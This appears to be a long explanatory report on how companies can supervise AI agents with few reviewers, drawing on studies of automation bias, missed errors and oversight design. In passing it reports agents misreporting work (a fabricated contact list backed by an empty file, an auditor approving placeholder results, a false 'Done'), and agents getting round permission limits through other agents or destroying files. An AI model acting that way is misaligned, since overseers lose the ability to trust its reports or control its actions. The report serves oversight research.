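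All of these numbers are invented. A company is least likely to know the 70% figure, because nobody counts the faults that a manager looked at and accepted. Psychologists were studying why people miss such faults long before language models existed, and their experiments point to four causes.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some of the student participants had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and all of them had instruments that were always right.

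When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When it recommended the wrong action, they followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments showed it was wrong. The same researchers found similar errors among professional pilots, who have more at stake than students.

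Both errors could happen in the launch department. If the agent's daily list of problems leaves out the packaging text, the manager may not think to ask about it. If the agent wrongly recommends booking the printer, she may agree even though the lawyer's email is in her own inbox.

### Declining vigilance

People also get worse at noticing problems the longer they watch for them. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate stayed near that level for the rest of the two-hour session.

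Attention also seems to decline when people approve an agent's actions, even though this is less monotonous than watching a pointer and each request requires a click. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

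Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that fall may be because people who click through requests quickly also reach the fiftieth sooner.

Anthropic published the test to support a feature that replaces most human approvals with an automated check, so it stood to benefit if people did poorly. Bad commands in the test environment also could not damage anything belonging to the testers. Still, the result is far below the 70% in the example, and the bad commands were not subtle.

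The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval to the check would have raised the total to 943. A company that relies on people to catch what its software misses should not assume that the two make different mistakes.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by having volunteers look for a tool in pictures of objects, much as a security officer looks through luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, people give up each search sooner.

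The last of these conditions matches the launch department, where 1% of actions are faulty and the manager recognises 70% of the faults she opens. Reading a message differs from searching a picture, so the match is no proof that 70% is realistic. But the experiment suggests what could happen as agents improve. Suppose the faults fall from 20 a week to two, and the manager now recognises only half of those she opens:

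2,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.1

She would catch one fault every ten weeks. The department would still be much better off, because about two faults a week would get through instead of almost 19. However, her review would provide hardly any protection against those two, and one of them might be the message to the printer.

### Loss of skill and context

The fourth cause develops over months or years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that companies automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. That person no longer practises the job and loses track of its current state, which they used to know from doing it. When the machine fails, they have to take over a situation that is probably harder than usual.

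*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether experienced doctors at four Polish centres lost skill after gaining access to AI that points out growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced the AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

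In coordination work, lost context may matter sooner than lost skill. A manager who follows up with a lawyer every week learns that "fine by me" sometimes means "I have not read it yet". After an agent has followed up for her for a year, she may read the same words in a log and see no problem. Programmers already report something similar. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* compared reviewing an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting, and another struggled even to change a font size.

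Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the attention and judgement that supervision requires. They say current products make this worse by requiring a stream of approvals without helping people understand what they approve. They also warn of a feedback loop, because developers train models partly on people's reactions and careless approval could reinforce poor work in future agents. Their position paper relies on other researchers' experiments, which make the decline plausible but do not show how quickly it would affect an office manager who still does some of the work herself.

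### A hidden defect that passes the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed how people check an agent's work when nothing appears to be wrong. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's six programs were correct, two had an error that made an automatic test fail, and two had an error that the test did not detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee a correct program.

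In one task, the agent had to calculate what a member owed after refunds and cancellations, but its program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error. The simplest way to find it was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). Most of the repairs followed a check of something the task required. The researchers also traced how far each attempt got.

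| Stage of checking | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did anything beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

The other two repairs came from participants who found the error without a targeted check. Almost everyone did some checking, but in 23 cases it was too general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own program. About half of the attempts produced revealing evidence, but in five of those cases the participant looked at the evidence and did not realise what it meant.

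Participants had little sense of when they had failed. After 34 of the 43 errors they did not repair, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success. A company will therefore learn little about the quality of its supervisors' checks by asking them whether they are sure.

The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they dealt with the silent error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. They also rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they succeeded. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably distinguish success from failure, so a company could not rely on them to detect when its supervisors had stopped paying attention.

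Knowledge of the work made a large difference. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of agents made no detectable difference. A manager who supervises packaging, hiring and travel may be an expert in one of them and a beginner in the others, where she would probably miss more errors.

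The results also suggest that people can improve. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had performed, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a failed test, but only one of 11 that came after they had completed a fault-free task in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a single good result can be enough to make a supervisor less careful.

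Dissanayake and colleagues chose which errors participants faced, and some were much harder to repair than others. Participants repaired 75% of the errors in the refund task but only 8% in another. The overall rate of 39% would have differed with other tasks, so the stages at which people failed are more informative than the rate.

### Wrong answers to everyday questions

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, because that is where people use agents most. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface for developers, and that no other field made up more than a few per cent.

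The difference could raise or lower detection rates. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but a manager cannot test a message to the lawyer before sending it. But she can read the message in a few seconds, while a change to a program may be hundreds of lines long.

Anthropic had its model Claude rate about a million agent actions, including some coordination work, from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent was working. Sending meeting reminders to participants scored 7.6 for independence and 1.7 for risk. People thus seem willing to let agents do this work unsupervised, which makes sense for a single reminder. But a reminder with the wrong deadline for the printer would probably get the same low risk score, because the rating depends on the kind of action and not on how much a mistake could harm the launch.

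The evidence closest to office work comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three small studies of an agent that searches websites and fills in forms. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants supervised several errands at once and could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over the browser.

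One errand was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

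In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary. They identified only 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, the lowest share of the three, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The three summaries came with different questions, so the comparison is rough. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked reasonable, although a reasonable procedure can still include a mistake such as a misread price.

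The third study compared the agent's ordinary record of its work with a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence. Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the new display, a difference too small to count as an improvement. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements with the new display came from participants accepting right answers that others had rejected.

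The new display helped people find errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green tick beside each requirement may have contributed, since it appeared whenever the agent had recorded the requirement as met, even if it was not. A manager's dashboard that takes its status colours from agents' reports could have the same effect.

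The three main detection rates can replace the invented 70% in the launch department, where the manager faces 20 faults a week.

| Study | What people had to notice | Share caught | Faults caught if she opens 10% | Faults caught if she opens everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command among routine requests | 14% | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent error in a short program | 39% | 0.8 | 7.9 |
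| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A wrong answer from a web search | 54% | 1.1 | 10.8 |

Rates in an office could differ from these. Participants in the second and third studies had only a few tasks and no other duties, so a busy manager might notice fewer mistakes than they did. But she might notice more because she knows her department and is affected by the results. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said he read every line of an agent's code for serious projects, since colleagues would rely on him in meetings to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" for a quick demonstration.

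### Complacency or better-aimed attention

As people gain experience with agents, they approve fewer actions individually. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

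Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which may require better judgement about where to look. Data on the company's own staff support the idea that less intervention can be reasonable. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

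The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could also come from people making the same objections in a different way, or even making fewer of them. When a new user refuses a step that the agent has asked to take, this does not count as an interruption, but a user who has switched off approval can object only by interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that experienced users still leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns.

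Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them, and only 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the mix is the same for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns:

0.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.03

Approval rates are also open to both interpretations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%. A high rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. If only one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99% of them. The test with planted commands is more worrying because the right response to those commands was to refuse them.

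Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so not every rejection means they caught a mistake. But the contrast suggests that they save their attention for decisions that shape the work. They also avoid smaller decisions, and 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about system commands.

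*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with developers who supervised agents. They seldom watched an agent while it worked. They put effort into instructions and plans beforehand, then used four shortcuts to review the result. Each shortcut has a counterpart in the launch department.

| Developers' shortcut | Counterpart in the launch department | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
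| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Approve a plan to chase three teams, then skip the messages | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passed tests as proof | Assume a meeting is right because everybody accepted | The agent invited the wrong lawyer |
| Skim for anything odd | Glance down the list of reminders | The faulty reminder looks like the others |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accept its reading of a foreign packaging law | The law has an exception |

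The developers used these shortcuts because they could not read everything, and the shortcuts probably worked most of the time. The last one is the most dangerous because it leads people to do the least checking in the areas they know least about. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of the language. Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only if the agents don't make the same mistake.

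Each explanation is probably right about a different kind of error. Experienced supervisors seem to focus on plans and visible trouble, and they may well catch more of the mistakes that appear there. Experience does not seem to help people catch silent errors, which appear in neither place. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents repaired no more silent errors than less frequent users did.

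### Claims reviewed in 1.2 seconds

A rule that a qualified person must review every case does not guarantee that anyone examines it. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) described how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used a program called PxDx to compare each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the refusal.

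According to the company records that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In total, that is:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

The doctors signed refusals in batches, so the 1.2-second average does not mean that anyone looked at each claim for that long. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 refusals without opening a patient's file.

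Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. The company said PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. However, a patient whose insurer refuses a claim may still have to pay the bill.

The published figures do not show how many refusals were wrong. If the list of diagnoses was accurate, most refusals may have been correct under the insurance terms, and a longer review would have changed few of them. But the doctors could not have found the exceptions, such as a patient with an unusual reason for a test, without opening the files. Cigna's records would still contain a doctor's signature for every refusal.

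## Ways to organise supervision with few people

A company with few supervisors has to decide which of its agents' actions a person should check, and how to guard against mistakes in the rest. The main ways to organise supervision catch different mistakes, so most companies will need several.

### Approval for costly or irreversible actions

The launch manager could let the agents send reminders and move internal meetings freely, but require her approval before they commit money, write to a customer or delete a record. If 40 of the week's 2,000 actions need her approval and she spends five minutes on each of those, she needs 3 hours and 20 minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends a similar division. It also recommends human review of any action that is new or about which the agent has low confidence.

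Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions stops mistakes before they do harm, provided the rule covers the right actions. An email to a printing company may look routine but commit the department to a print run, so the rule should depend on a message's recipient and consequences. Software can also make some actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes so that somebody can cancel them.

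The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than they reject individual requests, but few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command that appeared among routine ones. The list of actions that need approval therefore has to stay short.

A list that grows too long leads to "oversight saturation", which the Australian framework warns about and recommends preventing with a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. The company would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how many they overrule. When the load exceeded the maximum, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Any sensible maximum would have been lower than the rate at which Cigna's doctors signed refusals.

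### Limits on what an agent may do

Permissions limit what an agent can do even when nobody is watching it. If the scheduling agent's account cannot delete anything, the agent cannot delete a calendar, even if it misreads a request or follows instructions in a stranger's email.

An agent can get around its limits by asking an agent with wider permissions to act for it. For example, a scheduling agent that cannot spend money might ask the purchasing agent to pay a printer's deposit, and the purchasing agent might assume that somebody authorised the request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agents check for authority at each sensitive step and pass on only the permissions a task needs. Each agent should also have its own account instead of borrowing an employee's, and should shut down after a set time in case people forget it is running.

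*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes what agents can do without effective limits. In its case studies, people led agents to destroy files, exhaust computing resources in endless loops and otherwise act against their owners' interests. The cases show that such harm is possible, but not how often it would happen in an office.

Narrow permissions also have a drawback, because an agent that lacks a tool or a file has to stop and ask. Each request may become an exception for the manager to handle, and in EntCollabBench many tasks failed when one restricted agent had to hand work to another. A company can begin with narrow permissions and widen them gradually. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose, as a rule of thumb, widening them only where there is evidence that the system detects its failures and can recover safely. Their review found better evidence for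 agents' wider access to tools than for their ability to complete tasks reliably or recover from errors.

### Random audits

A random audit catches few mistakes, but it shows how common they are. If a share *p* of all actions is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen actions include no fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the company needs a clean sample large enough to make that chance 5% or less:

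(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, all without error | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 100 hours |

If an audit of *n* cases finds no faults, that is evidence that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The launch department would probably fail the audit of 299 cases, because 1% of its actions are faulty, so the sample would contain about three faults.

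Confirming a very low error rate means checking many actions. If the manager opens 200 a week, she needs 15 weeks to reach 2,995. By then the vendor may have replaced the model, and the early cases would no longer be good evidence about her current agents.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every fault in the cases she opens. If she recognises 70% of them, she needs 427 clean cases instead of 299 to support a fault rate below 1%, and if she recognises 39%, she needs 767. A hurried auditor will miss more faults and make the agents look better than they are, so audited cases should get more time than everyday ones.

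### Opening the riskiest actions first

To catch more faults in the same time, the manager can open the actions most likely to be wrong. Choosing 200 of the 2,000 actions at random, she caught 1.4 of the week's 20 faults. Suppose software now ranks the actions by risk, and half the faults are among the 200 at the top:

20 × 0.5 × 0.70 = 7

The supervisor catches five times as many faults without working longer, because one in 20 of the actions she opens is now faulty instead of one in 100. Her detection rate might also rise, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common.

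Thirteen faults still get through, ten of them among the 1,800 actions she never opens. The ranking could be much worse than this example assumes, because software may rate every reminder as harmless, even one with the wrong deadline.

The manager can test the ranking by also opening 40 random actions from the other 1,800, which takes 80 minutes a week. She would recognise a fault among them only about once every six weeks, so this adds little direct protection. But if those faults have something in common, such as a conditional promise, the company can change the ranking to account for it.

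### Reports checked against independent records

When an agent reports that it has booked the printer, the manager can look for the printer's own confirmation. Zhu and Cai argue more generally that verification should compare the actual result with the goal, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. Such a check would have shown that the pull request still had conflicts when the coding agent reported "Done".

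Checking an agent's report against a record takes little effort when somebody else already keeps the record, and ordinary software can often run the check on every action. The check doesn't help when the only evidence is a phone call, or when the agent wrote the record itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list.

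Checking that the file existed would not have caught the mistake, but opening it would have. A company that automates its checks also has to distinguish between whether a record exists and whether it is correct. A calendar entry called "Packaging approved" shows only that a person or an agent created it.

### Planted errors

A company can measure its supervisors' detection rate by placing known mistakes among the actions they review. If it plants 20 and the manager catches 14, her rate is probably around 70%, although a sample that small is compatible with anything from 46% to 88%. The result also helps to estimate how many real faults she missed. If she catches seven in a week, the actions she opened probably contained about ten:

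7 / 0.70 = 10

Planting errors works only if they are about as hard to spot as real ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests also using past cases from the company, once someone has had time to establish the right answer. If reviewers miss many of these cases under their normal workload, the company learns which known kinds of fault its supervision lets through. The software must also cancel any planted action that the manager approves, or a test message could reach the printer.

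Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows that the method can reveal a serious weakness. Telling reviewers what they missed may also help them improve, as it seemed to do in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### Rotation and practice without AI

Rotation and practice may keep the detection rate from falling, though they do not catch any particular mistake. Mackworth's experiment on vigilance suggests that two managers who take turns might catch more mistakes than one manager who reviews for two hours, but he did not test this on office reviews. A drawback of rotation is that both managers have to know the lawyer, the printer and the history of the project.

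*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends reserving some decisions for people, so that they stay engaged and keep the skills they need to judge an agent's work. Handling 5% of the 2,000 actions themselves, at five minutes each, would take the launch department's staff more than eight hours a week. It would take less time for the manager to take over one workflow for a week every few months. She would again hear how the lawyer sounds when the lawyer has not read the text. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that skills fade without practice, but it did not test how much practice would preserve them.

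### AI reviewers and divided checks

An AI reviewer can read all 2,000 actions. A common design divides the checks among several agents, and *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether this division helps with financial documents. A program wrote 300 fictional credit memos, which assess whether a customer can repay a loan, and inserted defects such as conflicting income figures. Either one agent checked each memo against all six requirements, or three agents using the same model checked two each.

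| Model | Defects caught by one agent | Defects caught by three | False alarms from one agent | False alarms from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% | 73.3% | 16.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% | 83.4% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Dividing the work among three agents helped three of the models catch more defects. For defects that came with a plausible explanation, such as a claim that an income figure left out overtime, these models caught 8 to 10 percentage points more. But the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that an agent flagged, rose with every model. An accuracy score that weights missed defects and false alarms equally changed by two points or less, and the three agents processed more than twice as much text.

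If the rates for Claude Haiku applied to the launch department, three agents would catch about one more of the 20 faults each week and raise about 24 more false alarms among the 1,980 correct actions. At two minutes per alarm, the manager would spend 48 minutes to catch one more fault. That is worthwhile for a fault that would have ruined a print run, but not for a misspelt name.

Dividing the work caused some of the false alarms. One agent using Claude Sonnet flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance to a customer's income, because it had not seen the requirement that covered such sums. When each agent could also see the requirements assigned to the others, Sonnet's false alarms fell from 1.3% to 0.3%. With all four models, running a single agent three times and flagging whatever any run flagged caught more defects than dividing the work. With both Claude models, it also gave a better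 balance between missed defects and false alarms.

The memos were short, and 37% of the items checked had a defect, far more than in ordinary work. All the defects were contradictions or arithmetic mistakes within a single document. An agent that misreads an email may write a consistent message to the printer, and a reviewer that sees only the message cannot check it against the email.

### Errors that worker and reviewer share

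A reviewer is of most use when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of the faults it is capable of recognising, but eight of the 20 faults come from a misreading that it shares with the agent that did the work. It catches 80% of the other 12:

12 × 0.8 = 9.6

About ten faults remain. A second reviewer of the same kind could catch about two more, but no number of such reviewers would bring the total below eight. For example, if both the agent and the reviewer misread "I can clear it on Wednesday" as a firm promise, repeated checks won't catch the error.

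Models share many errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from test questions, so it does not show what share of office mistakes a reviewer would miss. Using models from different companies may help, but the agents in AI Village came from different companies and still believed in the same list. A reviewer with evidence that the first agent did not use, such as the lawyer's original email, is more likely to notice the mistake.

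### When every agent assumes another has checked

An AI reviewer can also fail because nobody has given it the right job. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which separate agents plan experiments, write the programs, audit the results and draft a scientific paper. In one robotics project, the researchers had required six results to pass a statistical test before writing could begin. The auditor approved the data, and the system drafted a paper.

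The next morning, the researchers found that more than thirty results files contained only placeholders. The auditor had confirmed that the folders existed and held the right number of files, but it had not opened the files. The planning agent relied on the auditor, the auditor left the statistical test to a later reviewer, and the writing agent relied on the planning agent.

The researchers then gave the same files and the audit report to a single model, told it only that it was taking over the project, and asked it to decide the next step. It opened the files and noticed the problem immediately. This was one test, designed around a failure the researchers already knew about, so it does not show that one agent is generally better than four. The auditor had also found serious problems in its other reports. A company could reduce the risk by making one agent responsible for opening the files,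 or by using ordinary software to block further work while they are empty.

### What a person caught in an X-ray experiment

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) shows what a person can add to a team of agents. One scientist directed agents that ran X-ray measurements of tiny crystals at a US national laboratory, in three sessions totalling more than 50 hours. The researchers kept every message and used AI models to trace who introduced, caught and fixed each error.

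The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but started 18% of all corrections in the first and third sessions, and 8% in the second, by catching someone else's error. In one case, the agents had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on a map of the measurements that they were still 0.05 millimetres apart, because the setting had no effect. The scientist also noticed that the agents had drifted towards measuring the wrong crystal structure.

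Agents reading programs and logs caught many errors, including some the scientist had made, such as a wrong folder and a number off by a factor of ten. The scientist was better at judging whether the results made physical sense. A launch manager might similarly learn more from next week's calendar than from a log of changes to it.

The study covers three experiments with one scientist and includes only errors that somebody caught. The scientist had expert knowledge and concentrated on one project at a time. A manager who supervises ten unrelated workflows would probably catch fewer errors.

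### A named person for each workflow

In Agon, no agent had the duty to open the files. A company can avoid a similar gap by making one person responsible for each workflow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends linking every agent's account to an owner who oversees the agent's setup and behaviour. If several people share an account, the log may show which agent wrote to the printer but not who was in charge of that agent. A company should name the owner in advance, because harm can come from several agents' reasonable actions without any one decisive mistake.

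Naming an owner takes little, but giving her time to do the job takes much more, and someone has to cover for her when she is away. There is little direct evidence that having an owner reduces mistakes, but it gives customers and colleagues someone to complain to, and it gives one person a reason to ask whether anybody has checked.

### Legal duties in the European Union and California

The EU's AI Act makes some human supervision compulsory. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the act, but most of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Employment is one of the eight areas listed in Annex III in which a system may be high-risk. For existing staff, the annex covers systems intended to make decisions about working conditions, promotion or dismissal. It also covers systems that allocate tasks based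 on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour.

Much coordination work therefore falls outside the high-risk rules, but a small change of purpose can bring it inside.

| Use of an agent | Likely position under the act |
|---|---|
| Arrange a meeting or summarise it | Outside the high-risk rules |
| Report that the packaging text is late | Outside, if the purpose is to follow the task |
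| Use late tasks to evaluate the lawyer | High-risk |
| Give a designer to the team with the earlier deadline | Outside |
| Give a task to whoever answered messages fastest last month | High-risk |
| Rank engineers by how much they help colleagues | High-risk |

The act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk, but not those that build profiles of people. A company model that tracks both projects and the people working on them could easily count as profiling and lose the exemption.

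Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires employers to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform workers and their representatives before using it at work. Neither article sets a maximum number of workflows per supervisor.

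The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the act's approach to oversight suits systems meant to work largely without people.

California's 2026 ban is narrower and covers firing decisions that AI makes alone. An agent that books meetings or compiles project reports makes no such decision. A dismissal that an agent recommends and a manager signs is a harder case, because her signature does not show that she considered it.

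### Whether the human is only there to take the blame

Critics can object that requiring human approval may only supply someone to blame. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how this could happen in software development. A person approves a new version because the automatic checks have succeeded, but those checks rely on the agents' own reports that the work is complete. The coordinating program confirms only that every step took place. Everyone follows the procedure, yet nobody has both the authority to approve the work and the capacity to check it. Adding another signature would not make mistakes less likely.

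A person named as the owner of an AI workflow needs both the authority and the capacity to supervise it. She can do more than take the blame if she can see the original records, stop an agent and refuse another workflow when she has too many. The company can also record her workload, the time she spent on each case and how many deliberately planted errors she caught, to show whether she had a fair chance to catch a mistake. If she had two seconds per approval, responsibility should move to the executive who set that pace.

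This reply depends on the company collecting the evidence, and executives who have already cut supervisors have little reason to measure whether they cut too many.
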